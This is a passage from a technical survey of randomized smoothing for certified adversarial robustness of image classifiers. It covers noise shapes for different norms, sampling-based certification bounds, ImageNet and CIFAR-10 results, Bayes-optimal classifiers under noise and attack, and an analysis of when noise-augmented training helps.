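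*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks designed to limit how fast their outputs can change, treats smoothing as another way to impose such a limit. Building the limit into a network requires restricting its layers, whereas the limit from smoothing depends only on the noise level, however irregular the base classifier is.

### Noise for other norms

Gaussian noise suits the ℓ2 norm because it spreads equally in all directions, so the worst case depends only on the length of the alteration. If the noise on each coordinate is instead uniform between −λ and λ, it fills a cube. Shifting the cube by t along one coordinate moves a share t/(2λ) of it outside its old position. When several coordinates shift, the total share moved is at most the sum of these shares, so the relevant measure is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified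 Robustness* (2021) proves that the vote share is Lipschitz in this norm with constant 1/(2λ), so the certified ℓ1 radius is 2λ(p_A − ½).

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, looked for the best shape of noise for each norm, meaning the one for which the majority class loses votes most slowly as the input changes when the vote is close to 50%. They found a sphere for ℓ2 and a cube for ℓ1. Their ImageNet experiments supported this. At an ℓ1 radius of 2.0, uniform noise certified 42% of images, compared with 26% for the Laplace noise used in the best earlier work. For ℓ2, none of the other round distributions they tried beat the Gaussian. For ℓ∞, the ideal shape is a polytope that is hard to sample from. Gaussian noise comes within a constant factor of the best possible, although the ℓ∞ radius it can certify shrinks as the number of pixels grows.

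### From a count of votes to a radius

The certification routine replaces the unknown p_A with the lower bound from its large second sample. This is safe because a smaller p_A gives a smaller radius.

For example, an image might be tested at σ = 0.5, with only 1,000 copies in the second sample to keep the numbers small. If the most common class in the first sample is "frog", and 990 of the 1,000 fresh copies are also classified as "frog", the observed share of 0.99 would give a radius of 1.16. But that share may exceed p_A by chance, so Cohen and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard method from 1934. The bound is the value of p_A at which a count of 990 or more would have a probability of exactly 0.1%. Here it is 0.976, at which an average of about 24 copies in 1,000 would go to other classes, compared with the 10 observed. The certified radius is therefore 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.976),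 or 0.99.

The table shows the same calculation for other counts, still at σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence.

| "Frog" votes | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 540 of 1,000 | 0.49 | none (abstain) |
| 990 of 1,000 | 0.976 | 0.99 |
| 9,900 of 10,000 | 0.987 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 of 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 of 10,000 | 0.9993 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 of 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

With 540 votes, "frog" has a majority in the sample, but the bound is below one half, so the routine abstains. With 99% of the votes, using ten times as many copies raises the radius from 0.99 to 1.11. If the share stays at 99%, no number of copies can raise the radius above 1.16.

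The last three rows show how the sample size limits the certified radius. Even if all n copies agree, the lower bound on p_A is only 0.001^(1/n), so the certified radius cannot exceed σΦ⁻¹(0.001^(1/n)). This limit rises very slowly with n. A radius of 4σ takes about 220,000 unanimous copies, and 5σ takes about 24 million. A base classifier that returns "frog" for every input has an infinite true radius, but any finite sample gives it only a finite certified radius.

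Sampling also gives each certificate up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so a test on 500 images would produce at most 0.5 false certificates on average.

Cohen and colleagues point out a further weakness in deployed systems. The guarantee concerns the exact vote probabilities, but the system estimates them from perhaps 100 noisy copies. An attacker who stays within the certified radius may still be able to push the true vote to just above one half, where a small sample cannot establish a winner. The system then abstains from answering most of the time. Abstention is less of a problem without an attacker. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, the prediction routine abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

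### The ImageNet results of 2019

Cohen and colleagues trained one base classifier at each of three noise levels and certified 500 ImageNet test images using 100,000 noisy copies of each. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent. The right-hand column gives the largest radius that a unanimous vote can certify with this many copies.

| σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | Largest possible radius |
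|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 1.91 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 12 | 3.81 |

As on CIFAR-10, no noise level is best at every radius. The paper's summary table lists the 19% at radius 2.0 under σ = 0.5. This must be a mistake, because a radius of 2.0 cannot be certified at that noise level with 100,000 copies, and the detailed results in the appendix list it under σ = 1.0. With only 500 images, differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

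The zeros at σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5 come from the limit on the radius, so they do not show that the classifier is vulnerable at those radii. At σ = 0.5, 29% of images were still certified at radius 1.5, and many of them may also be safe at 2.0.

In the same year, Salman and colleagues raised the figure at radius 0.5 from 49% to 56% with the same theorem and sampling routine. They changed only how they trained the base classifier, by attacking the smoothed classifier and then training on noisy copies of the altered images.

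### A certificate of stability, not of correctness

The theorem does not depend on the correct label. If 99% of the noisy copies of a frog image are classified as "toad", the smoothed classifier gets the same radius of 1.16 at σ = 0.5 as it would if they were classified as "frog", and within that distance it always calls the frog a toad. If a change within the certified radius could turn the image into a picture of something else, the classifier's answer would stay the same, so it would be wrong either before or after the change.

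Certified mistakes are common. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) tests smoothing on ImageNet at σ = 0.5 and a small radius of 0.14, using 2,000 noisy copies per image. Smoothing certified 70% of the images, but only 56% were both certified and correctly classified, so about one certificate in five protected a wrong answer.

A deployed system may receive an image that has already been altered. Suppose an attacker can move an image by at most 0.5, and the received image has a certified radius of 0.6. The original must lie within 0.5 of the received image, so the smoothed classifier would have given the same answer on the original. As Zargarbashi and colleagues explain, the user can then trust that the attack made no difference. Whether the answer was right depends on the base classifier. Averaged over the data, the correct class's share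 of the votes equals the base classifier's noisy accuracy, which is at most 1 − β_σ, the value that the noisy Bayes classifier reaches.

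## Is the ideal classifier under noise robust to attack without the vote?

The vote comes with a guarantee for any base classifier, but it takes thousands of queries per image. Someone who had the noisy Bayes classifier itself could instead try querying it once, on the image as received. Its answer would be somewhat stable, because the noisy posterior at a point averages over all the clean images that could have led there, and a small step hardly changes which ones are likely. For Gaussian noise, we can calculate how much a step of a given length can change the posterior.

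### How fast the ideal classifier's confidence can change

Take two classes, frogs and toads. The log-odds at a noisy input z are

L(z) = log P(frog | z) − log P(toad | z),

so the noisy Bayes classifier answers "frog" where L is above zero and "toad" where it is below. By Bayes' rule, L(z) equals log q_frog(z) − log q_toad(z) plus a constant that depends only on the priors.

The gradient of a function is the list of its slopes along every coordinate, and its length is the steepest slope in any direction. In the formula q_k(z) = ∫ p_k(x) φ_σ(z − x) dx, only the noise density depends on z, and its gradient is φ_σ(z − x)(x − z)/σ². Putting this inside the integral and dividing by q_k(z) gives

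∇ log q_k(z) = (m_k(z) − z) / σ²,

where m_k(z) is the average clean input given the noisy input z and the class k. This is Tweedie's formula, which *A Survey on Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems* (2024) proves line by line. Engineers mostly use it to remove noise. As *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, moving a noisy image by σ² times the gradient of its log density gives the average of all the plausible clean images.

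Subtracting the formula for toads from the one for frogs cancels z:

∇L(z) = (m_frog(z) − m_toad(z)) / σ².

The gradient is therefore an image. It is the average of the frog images that could have produced z, minus the average of the toad images that could have produced z, all divided by σ².

Let D be the largest distance between any two clean inputs. The two averages are at most D apart, so the log-odds L(z) change by at most D/σ² per unit of distance. A change to z shorter than |L(z)|σ²/D therefore cannot change the classifier's answer. With more than two classes, the same limit holds for each pair of classes.

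We can check this on data with just one frog image and one toad image, equally common and a distance Δ apart. The averages are then the images themselves, and the slope of the log-odds towards the frog is Δ/σ² everywhere. At the frog image the log-odds are Δ²/(2σ²). Dividing this by the slope gives a guaranteed radius of Δ/2, which is exact because the boundary lies halfway between the images.

That answer does not depend on the noise level. Doubling σ divides both the slope and the log-odds by four, so a gentle slope alone does not make a classifier robust.

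On varied data the guarantee can be far below the true radius. CIFAR-10 images with pixel values between 0 and 1 can be up to 55.4 apart. Suppose σ = 0.25 and an image has a single rival 10 away, which makes the log-odds at that image 800. The guaranteed radius is then 0.9, although the boundary is 5 away. The bound is loose because it allows for the two averages being at opposite ends of the data set, even though both are averages over images that could have produced the same z.

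Gaussian classes have infinite diameter, but the slope is still limited. *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (Saremi and Srivastava, 2020) derives the average clean input for a spherical Gaussian with standard deviation s. This is a weighted average of the noisy input and the class centre, with weight s²/(s² + σ²) on the noisy input. If both classes have the same s, the noisy input cancels again, and the gradient is the difference between the centres divided by s² + σ². This gradient is the same at every point, so the boundary is flat.

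### Gradients that look like the object

Because the ideal gradient is a difference between average images, following it should make a picture look more like the target class. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) tested this on a noise-trained ImageNet network in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* Starting from a photograph, they took 300 small steps, each in the direction that most increased the target class's average score over 20 noisy copies at σ = 0.5. They allowed a total change of up to 40 in the ℓ2 norm, about twenty times the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify at that noise level. The steps produced recognisable features of the target class with the noise-trained network, whereas they only made the photograph grainy with an ordinary one. The features often lacked overall coherence. A synthesised solar dish, for instance, came out as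 several overlapping dishes.

At a noise level of σ = 1.00, the steps tended to produce one whole instance of the target, while at σ = 0.25 they added small features of it all over the picture. The formula suggests a reason. At low noise, only clean images very similar to z could have produced it, so the two class averages share a layout and differ in details. At high noise, the averages cover much more varied images and differ in large shapes.

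Averaging over noisy copies does not seem to be the main cause, since the pictures were only slightly less developed with one copy instead of 20. However, Kaur and colleagues judged all of this by eye, and their procedure does not quite match the formula. They raised the target class's score alone, which gave better pictures than raising its probability. But training fixes only the differences between scores, because adding the same amount to every class's score leaves the network's probabilities unchanged.

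Image generators use the same gradient to produce images of a chosen class. *Don't be so negative! Score-based Generative Modeling with Oracle-assisted Guidance* (2023) sets out the identity behind this method, in which the gradient of the log density of noisy frog images equals the gradient for noisy images in general plus the gradient of log P(frog | z). An engineer can therefore make a general image generator produce frogs by adding the gradient of a classifier for noisy images. For this to work, the ideal classifier's gradient must contain whatever distinguishes frogs from other images.

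Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, prove that a Bayes-optimal classifier's gradient is confined to the parts of the image that help tell the classes apart. Tweedie's formula explains this for a background that is independent of both the object and the class, because the background's average given z is then the same for frogs and toads and cancels in the gradient.

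Srinivas and colleagues also measured the resemblance that Kaur and colleagues had judged by eye. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with increasing amounts of noise and used a standard perceptual similarity score to compare the networks' gradients with those of a diffusion model's log density. The similarity rose with the noise, peaked at an intermediate level and then fell. Penalising steep gradients directly, instead of adding noise, gave the same pattern. With moderate noise, the networks became less sensitive to changes that lead away from the set of natural images, while their sensitivity to changes within that set stayed about the same. With too much noise, they lost sensitivity to changes within the set as well, and accuracy fell steeply. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that the diffusion model is only a stand-in for the Bayes classifier. The diffusion model's gradient describes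 one class's images, including their backgrounds, whereas the log-odds gradient contains only the difference between classes.

The link also seems to work in reverse. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained classifiers to have image-like gradients and found that these classifiers resisted attacks significantly better.

### When a Bayes classifier is easy to attack

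A limit on the slope protects only inputs whose log-odds are far from zero. The number of such inputs depends on the shapes of the classes. Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, studied this for the Bayes classifier with no noise added to the data.

The Bayes-optimal classifier is provably robust when the classes are symmetric in a particular sense. In the proof, each class is a curved surface in the space of images, made up of many flat pieces with a little Gaussian spread around each. If the spread is tiny and equal in both classes, and the pieces have matching variances, the classifier in effect picks the class with the nearer piece. An alteration of length |δ| changes the distance to any piece by at most |δ|, so if the surfaces are at least d apart, almost every input is safe from alterations shorter than d/2. This result does not depend on the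 number of pixels, so high dimension alone does not make the best classifier vulnerable.

The Bayes classifier is vulnerable when one class varies much less than the other in some direction. Suppose some measurement of an image is almost the same for every frog, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, while for toads it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The Bayes classifier answers "frog" in a narrow band around 0 and "toad" everywhere else. The band ends only 0.03 from the centre, so an attacker can push any frog out of it with a very small change.

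Gaussian noise reduces this asymmetry by adding σ² to both variances. The table shows the noisy Bayes classifier for equally common frogs and toads. The right-hand column gives the share of clean inputs that the classifier still classifies correctly after the worst attack of size 0.25.

| σ | "Frog" band ends at | Accuracy on clean inputs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.03 | 98.7% | 39% |
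| 0.14 | ±0.28 | 88.9% | 80% |
| 0.25 | ±0.43 | 83.2% | 75% |

At σ = 0.14 the band is just wide enough to keep the frogs inside it when an attacker moves them by 0.25. More noise than that only widens the band further into the toads. Unlike in the two-image case, the noise here changes which inputs are safe, but the wider band also makes the classifier mislabel toads that look like frogs.

Richardson and Weiss tested their theory on synthetic images of faces and digits, drawn from models fitted to real images so that they could compute the Bayes classifier exactly. When the task was to tell male from female faces, attacks on the symmetric version of the data needed an average length of 3.3, and the faces visibly changed. When they added a rare, widely spread component to each class, a length of 0.9 was enough, and the change was hard to see.

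### Why a trained network need not inherit the robustness

Richardson and Weiss also trained convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, on all 15 of their symmetric data sets. Every network was highly accurate but much easier to fool than the Bayes classifier. For smiling against unsmiling faces, the average successful attack on the network had a length of 0.86, compared with 3.14 for the Bayes classifier. Making the networks wider or deeper did not help, nor did using up to a million training images. On the same images, the average was 2.23 for a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, an older type of classifier. The training data therefore contained enough information to learn a far more robust rule than the networks did.

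One of their smaller demonstrations is nearly the same as the two-image example. Each class consisted of noisy copies of a single face, with 49,152 numbers per image. The Bayes boundary is the plane halfway between the two faces, and crossing it takes a large, visible change to the image. A network trained on these noisy copies still learned a boundary that tiny changes could cross.

This can happen because a low training loss constrains a network's outputs much more tightly than their slopes. Suppose a network's log-odds equal the ideal ones plus a ripple of height 0.1 that repeats every 0.06 units. The ripple raises the expected log loss by less than 0.002 but changes the slope by up to about 10 per unit. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026) makes the general point that a classifier can generalise well under the log loss while its gradient differs from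 the true one. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) recommends adversarial training, which means training on attacked images, for classifiers of noisy images because ordinary training is not known to give them intelligible gradients. Kaur and colleagues' pictures suggest that noise-trained networks often have intelligible gradients, but a low loss does not guarantee them.

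A further problem with a single query on the received image is that training hardly constrains the network there. At σ = 0.25, the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image lie about 13.9 from it, and noisy copies of other images are practically never much closer. The network's outputs within a distance of 12 of every clean image could therefore be arbitrary with practically no effect on its training loss. Both the clean image and the attacked one, perhaps 0.5 away, lie in this region. The formula for the noisy posterior defines the ideal answer there, but a network has to extrapolate to it from points much farther out.

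The vote avoids this by adding noise before every query. If test images come from the same distribution as the training images, their noisy copies come from exactly the distribution that the network trained on. An attack shifts the copies, but not by much compared with their spread. The total variation distance measures the difference between two distributions by the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event. For two Gaussian clouds whose centres are |δ| apart, it is

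2Φ(|δ| / 2σ) − 1,

which is 0.38 for an attack of length 0.5 at σ = 0.5. If the network errs on 5% of the noisy copies of an image, it errs on at most 43% of the copies after the attack, so the correct class keeps its majority. The sharper calculation in the smoothing theorem lowers that 43% to 26%.

At σ = 0.25 the same attack gives a distance of 0.68, so good performance on the original's noisy copies guarantees much less about performance on the attacked ones. The argument doesn't depend on the network's slope in either case. The network with the ripple would be easy to fool at inputs near its boundary, but its vote would be almost exactly the same as the ideal classifier's. The vote requires accuracy under noise, which is closely related to what noise-augmented training optimises.

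### The best classifier against an attacker

The noisy Bayes classifier is optimal against random noise. The adversarial Bayes classifier is optimal against an attacker who can move every input by up to r. Its error counts an input as wrong if any point within r of it gets the wrong label:

error at radius r = P(some x′ with |x′ − x| ≤ r has f(x′) ≠ y).

The adversarial Bayes classifier f minimises this error. At r = 0 it is the ordinary Bayes classifier.

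For two equally common spherical Gaussian classes with equal spread, the ordinary, noisy and adversarial Bayes classifiers all use the plane halfway between the centres, as long as r is less than half the distance between them. Other Gaussian classes require a particular noise level. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, gives the adversarial Bayes classifier for two classes with opposite means and the same covariance. When the features are independent, its weights are

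w_i = μ_i / (s_i² + τ),

which is the formula for the noisy Bayes classifier in the earlier example with two Gaussian features, with τ in place of σ². The number τ depends on the attack radius through the equation τ|w| = r. For these data, the classifier that is best against an attacker is therefore also the noisy Bayes classifier at σ = √τ. In the two-feature example, the right noise level is about 0.19 for attacks of size 0.1, 0.55 for size 0.25 and 0.98 for size 0.5.

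Kumano proves that a simplified transformer can learn these optimal classifiers from attacked examples but not from clean data, even an unlimited amount. Because the formulas match, training with noise at the right level would also lead to the optimal weights, without any attacks. Finding that level requires knowing r and the variances of the data.

The match is nearly as good in the frog-band example. No classifier can exceed 80% accuracy there against attacks of size 0.25, and the noisy Bayes classifier at σ = 0.14 reaches 80% to within rounding.

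When class sizes are unequal, the ideal classifier under noise can misclassify clean inputs even though another classifier makes no errors under attack. Suppose the data are again two images 1 unit apart, but the frog is now nine times as common as the toad. At σ = 0.5, even a noisy input that coincides with the toad image is slightly more likely to come from the frog. The noisy Bayes classifier therefore calls both images "frog" and gets 10% of clean inputs wrong. Against an attack of size 0.4, a boundary anywhere from just over 0.4 to just under 0.6 of the way between the images makes no errors. The results differ because noise can turn either image into the same input, so the best guess depends on how common each class is, whereas an attack of size 0.4 is too small to do this.

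That example also has many adversarial Bayes classifiers. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) shows that such classifiers can differ in their accuracy on unattacked inputs, so choosing carefully among them can reduce the accuracy lost in exchange for robustness. In many of the paper's examples, the adversarial boundary lies close to the ordinary Bayes boundary.

### What robustness costs, and how to learn it

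Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, relate a classifier's error under attack to the amount by which its ordinary error exceeds the Bayes error and the share of inputs within r of its boundary. The error under attack exceeds the ordinary Bayes error by at least half the sum of these two quantities and at most the full sum. For example, if a classifier's ordinary error is 3 percentage points above the Bayes error and 10% of inputs lie within r of its boundary, an attacker can raise its error to between 6.5 and 13 points above the Bayes error.

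Some of this loss is unavoidable even for someone who knows the data distribution. Where the more likely label changes for a short stretch and then changes back, a classifier can either ignore the stretch and misclassify the inputs in it, or keep the stretch and let an attacker exploit the boundaries on either side. The narrower the stretch, the fewer inputs the classifier misclassifies by ignoring it. Adding Gaussian noise has a similar effect to ignoring the stretch, because it blurs away regions much narrower than σ.

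Zhang and colleagues also calculate how much smoothing a particular classifier needs to lose as little as possible in the worst case. When the posterior varies about as fast as a straight line, the best smoothing width grows like √r, up to constant factors, which is much wider than r for small attacks. In most cases, the Gaussian examples also needed noise with a standard deviation larger than the attack radius, although neither result determines the best σ for photographs.

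Knowing the optimal boundary does not give an efficient way to learn it. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, point out that smoothing away the small islands where an attacker can flip a classifier's answer also introduces errors when the correct boundary is not a single plane. If the correct class is a band between two parallel planes, and the band is much narrower than the noise, a vote removes the band along with the islands.

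Their own algorithm fits a polynomial to the labels, with an extra input that roughly represents distance to the boundary. Constraining the polynomial's slopes turns this extra input into a limit on how much an attack can change the output. For Gaussian data, they prove that the resulting classifier is robust and nearly as accurate as the best robust one. Robustness here means that at most a fraction Kr of inputs may lie within distance r of the boundary, so a smaller K is a stricter requirement. When Kr is no larger than about ε, the running time for d input numbers and an allowed extra error of ε is roughly d to the power K²/ε², ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponent. With K = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is d¹⁰⁰, which is infeasible even for the smallest images.

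## When does training with noise help the smoothed classifier?

Engineers usually train the base classifier at the same noise level they use for smoothing, although the smoothing theorem doesn't require this. Pal and Sulam treat the two levels as separate settings, α for training and β for smoothing. They assume the required certified radius has already fixed β and ask which α gives the most accurate smoothed classifier.

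They measure excess clean risk, which is the smoothed classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs minus the Bayes error. They count noise training as helpful if some α above zero gives a lower excess clean risk than α = 0. They don't consider certified accuracy, except to note that errors on clean inputs also count as errors under attack.

For two classes, 0 and 1, they construct the ideal smoothed classifier as follows:

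1. Blur the clean posterior of class 1 with the training noise.
2. Let the base classifier answer 1 wherever the result is at least one half, and 0 elsewhere.
3. Blur those answers with the smoothing noise, which gives the share of votes for class 1.
4. Let the smoothed classifier answer 1 wherever that share is at least one half.

Step 1 is the plain convolution, which leaves out the data density. Each of their theorems therefore needs checking against the correct noisy posterior.

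### When the regions of a class lie far apart

A classifier's decision region for a class is the set of inputs it assigns to that class, and this region may have several separate pieces. Pal and Sulam call the distance between the pieces for class 1 the interference distance. Informally, this is the average distance over pairs of pieces, but the theorems use the smallest or largest distance.

In the first theorem, the pieces are balls, the noise is uniform over a ball of radius α or β, and the gaps between the pieces are wider than either radius. Because the surface of a piece curves away, less than half of the noise around a point on the surface falls inside the piece, so blurring moves the boundary inwards. Each piece shrinks once from the training noise and again from the smoothing vote, and its neighbours are too far away to offset the loss. Any training noise therefore makes the smoothed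 classifier less accurate.

The theorem also holds for the correct noisy posterior if the data density is uniform and the balls are not close to the edge of the data. It can fail with other densities. For example, suppose inputs lie on a line, and class 1 occupies intervals 0.2 wide that are at least 1 apart. Inputs are nine times as dense inside these intervals as between them, and the smoothing noise is uniform on ±0.25.

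A base classifier trained on clean data predicts class 1 exactly on the intervals. Even at the centre of an interval, only 0.2 / 0.5 = 40% of the noisy copies fall inside it, so the smoothed classifier misclassifies every class-1 input. Training with noise on ±0.1 moves each boundary of the base classifier 0.08 outwards into the sparser region, as in the earlier one-dimensional example. The base classifier then predicts class 1 on intervals 0.36 wide, and class 1 gets 72% of the votes at their centres. The smoothed classifier now labels every class-1 input correctly and misclassifies only the class-0 inputs within 0.08 of a class-1 interval. It makes less than a tenth as many errors as before, and moving the intervals farther apart would not change this.

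### A bound that grows with both kinds of noise

Pal and Sulam also prove an upper bound on the excess clean risk for any data in a bounded domain. When the labels are certain and an input lies deeper inside its region than the median length of the training noise, at least half of the noise around it stays in the region, so the base classifier keeps its label. If the input lies deeper than the sum of the median lengths of the training noise and the smoothing noise, the vote keeps its label too. The excess clean risk is therefore at most the share of inputs that do not lie that deep, which grows with both α and β.

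They take the growth with α as a sign that noise training can be harmful in general, but the actual risk can fall while an upper bound on it rises. For images, the bound is also uninformative, because it only limits the excess risk to 100%. At σ = 0.25, the two median lengths for CIFAR-10 add up to about 27.7, but if pixel values run from 0 to 1, no valid image is more than 0.5 from the boundary of the valid range.

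The proof works for the correct noisy posterior if the data density is uniform. For other densities, the bound needs a new proof. In the earlier example with noise on ±0.1, the median length of the noise was 0.05, so the proof would guarantee the label of every input more than 0.05 from the class boundary. But the correct boundary moved by 0.08, so some of those inputs changed label.

### When the regions lie close together

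Pal and Sulam show that training with noise can help, using an example in which the noise joins the two pieces of one class's region. The data are uniform between −0.25 and 0.25. Class 0 occupies the middle 0.04 of this interval, and class 1 occupies the rest, which contains 92% of the inputs. The smoothing noise is uniform between −0.465 and 0.465, so the noisy copies of an input cover a window 0.93 wide.

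The clean-trained classifier is set to output 0 outside the range of the data. The two stretches of class 1 total 0.46 in width, just under half of the window, so the vote returns 0 everywhere and is wrong on 92% of inputs. With training noise on ±0.05, even a noisy input in the middle of the gap has a 60% chance of coming from class 1. The base classifier therefore outputs 1 across the whole range of the data, which is 0.5 wide and just enough for a majority. The smoothed classifier then returns 1 for every input and is wrong only on the 8% in the gap.

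According to Pal and Sulam, the benefit disappears when the gap is wider than 0.05, half the width of the training noise, because the noise cannot fill it. They conclude that the interference distance directly controls whether noise training helps.

The improvement from 92% to 8% holds for the correct noisy posterior because the data density is uniform, but the cut-off does not hold. A noisy input at 0.28 must come from a clean input between 0.23 and 0.25, where the label is always 1. The correct noise-trained classifier therefore outputs 1 out to 0.3 on both sides, while the convolution gives 0 beyond 0.25. With a gap of 0.06, the convolution predicts an error rate of 88% with or without training noise. The correct noise-trained classifier lowers the error rate to 16%, even though it still outputs 0 where there are no noisy inputs.

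The example also depends on the clean-trained classifier predicting 0 outside the data. If it predicted 1 there, the vote would be wrong on only 8% of inputs, even without noise training. Clean data doesn't determine which it predicts, so much of the benefit in this example comes from noisy training examples where there are no clean ones.

### What the experiments found

In their synthetic experiments, Pal and Sulam placed discs of radius 10 at random in a square of side 100, rejecting any disc that came within a chosen distance of another. When the discs had to be at least 3 apart, no amount of training noise lowered the clean risk at any smoothing level. When they could lie closer together, training noise helped once the smoothing noise was large enough. The results agree with the theorems but do not test the convolution formula the theorems use, because the experiments used the same formula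 to construct the noise-trained classifier.

For real images, they trained a separate network at each of many values of α between 0 and 1 and smoothed each one at several values of β. They used Gaussian noise and two data sets, CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits). Each vote used 200 noisy copies for CIFAR-10 and 100 for MNIST. At every β they plotted, the α with the lowest clean error was above zero and often differed from β.

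They suggest that real images have a small interference distance, but they did not measure it and say that nobody yet knows how to do so efficiently. A simpler explanation is that clean training does not constrain a real network's outputs on noisy copies, whereas in the theorems the classifier with α = 0 outputs the clean posterior everywhere. Noise training would then help on real images whether the regions were close together or far apart.

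An appendix extends the analysis to imperfectly trained networks, but the general bound there has a gap. It limits how often two smoothed classifiers disagree by how often their base classifiers differ on clean inputs. Two base classifiers can agree on every clean image but differ on the noisy copies, in which case the smoothed classifiers may disagree on every image.

### How smoothing shrinks decision regions

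The shrinking in Pal and Sulam's first theorem also occurs for shapes other than balls. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, prove that any bounded decision region shrinks under a vote with enough Gaussian noise, meaning that the smallest ball containing it gets smaller. With still more noise, the region disappears.

When one of two classes occupies a ball of radius R, the centre is the last point that the smoothed classifier still assigns to that class as the noise grows. The centre switches class when the median length of the noise exceeds R, because most of its noisy copies then fall outside the ball. In d dimensions, this happens at a noise level σ of about R/√d. With R = 1, the region vanishes at σ = 0.65 in 3 dimensions and at σ = 0.14 in 50. The same calculation gives σ = 0.018 in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10.

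Mohapatra and colleagues enclose the range of valid images in a ball and conclude that if a class's region lies within that range, nothing in it can be certified at σ = 0.71 or above. A direct calculation for CIFAR-10 gives a much lower limit. A noisy copy of a uniformly mid-grey image is valid only if all 3,072 of its pixel values stay between 0 and 1. Once σ exceeds about 0.14, fewer than half of the copies are valid, and the fraction is even smaller for every other image. To certify anything at σ = 0.25, the base classifier's regions must therefore extend well beyond the valid images. Noise-augmented training provides labelled examples outside the valid range.

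Regions that extend to infinity can shrink too. At the tip of a right-angled corner in the plane, only a quarter of the noisy copies fall inside the corner, so the smoothed boundary moves inward from the tip. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that, for cones, this distance is proportional to σ. With ten classes and images of CIFAR-10 size, their theorem covers every cone whose sides make an angle of less than 83° with its axis, so even a nearly flat cone shrinks, although a half-space does not.

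Shrinking affects some classes more than others. The table shows the lowest and highest per-class accuracy (%) on unattacked CIFAR-10 images after smoothing. Without smoothing, the clean-trained network's per-class accuracy ranged from 78% to 96%.

| Smoothing noise σ | Trained on clean images: worst and best class | Trained with noise at σ: worst and best class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0 and 100 | 67 and 94 |
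| 0.25 | 0 and 72 | 55 and 90 |
| 0.50 | 0 and 98 | 46 and 84 |
| 1.00 | not reported | 22 and 73 |

Without noise training, at least eight of the ten classes had zero accuracy at σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.50, because the votes had collapsed onto one or two classes. Noise training prevented this collapse, but the gap in accuracy between the best and worst classes still widened from 27 points at σ = 0.12 to 51 points at σ = 1.00. Cats were the worst class at both of these noise levels.

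Mohapatra and colleagues explain that noise training expands compact classes, which counteracts the shrinking but can go too far. A variation on one of their examples shows both effects. Suppose frogs and toads are equally common and lie on a line. The frogs are all at 0, while 90% of the toads are at −1 and the other 10% are at 9. The smoothing noise has σ = 3.5.

A clean-trained classifier with boundaries halfway between the groups labels points from −0.5 to 4.5 as "frog". At 0, only 46% of the noisy copies fall in that range, so the smoothed classifier gets every frog wrong and every toad right. The noisy Bayes classifier at σ = 3.5 labels points from about −1.8 to 6.7 as "frog". This raises the "frog" vote to 67% at 0, but also to 57% at −1, so the smoothed classifier gets every frog right and only 10% of the toads. The total error falls from 50% to 45%, but the errors are now all on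 toads instead of frogs.

In this example, the base classifier is already the ideal one under noise, so better training would not remove the imbalance. Mohapatra and colleagues also averaged the training loss over more noisy copies of each image. With 10 copies per image at σ = 0.25, the accuracy of the worst class rose from 55% to 68%, but with 50 copies it fell to 48%. At σ = 0.50, 50 copies left the worst class at 0%. They see this as evidence of a fundamental problem with noise training. However, the number of copies does not change the expected loss or the classifier that minimises it, so the decline must come from how the networks trained, not from the ideal classifier.

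### Labels that noise can overrule

Noise training can also prevent a classifier from fitting its own training labels. *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) models this by centring a noise distribution on every training point and giving each location the label whose noise distributions have the highest total density there. The result is the noisy Bayes classifier for a data distribution that consists only of the training points, so it weights the data correctly.

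There is provably a critical noise level below which the classifier can reproduce any assignment of labels to the training points. Above this level, at least one assignment becomes impossible because, at some training point, the combined noise density from its neighbours exceeds the density from its own noise. The classifier mislabels that point if it has one label and all the others have another.

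The paper's illustration has nine points in a plane, one negative and eight positive, with noise uniform over a disc around each point. The nearest positive point is 0.5 from the negative one. When the discs have radius 1/8, the negative point keeps its label. When they have radius 2, the discs around three positive points cover the negative point, so positives outnumber negatives there and its label changes to positive.

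The critical noise level depends on the distances between training points. With Gaussian noise, the density at a training point from a neighbour at distance D is exp(−D²/2σ²) times the density from the point itself. If all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images were at least 5 apart, the neighbours' relative weights could not add up to 1 until σ exceeded 1.07. Gao and colleagues suggest that smoothing lowers accuracy partly because it reduces the set of possible labellings. If the images were spaced this far apart, that reduction could not explain errors on them at σ = 0.25 or 0.5.

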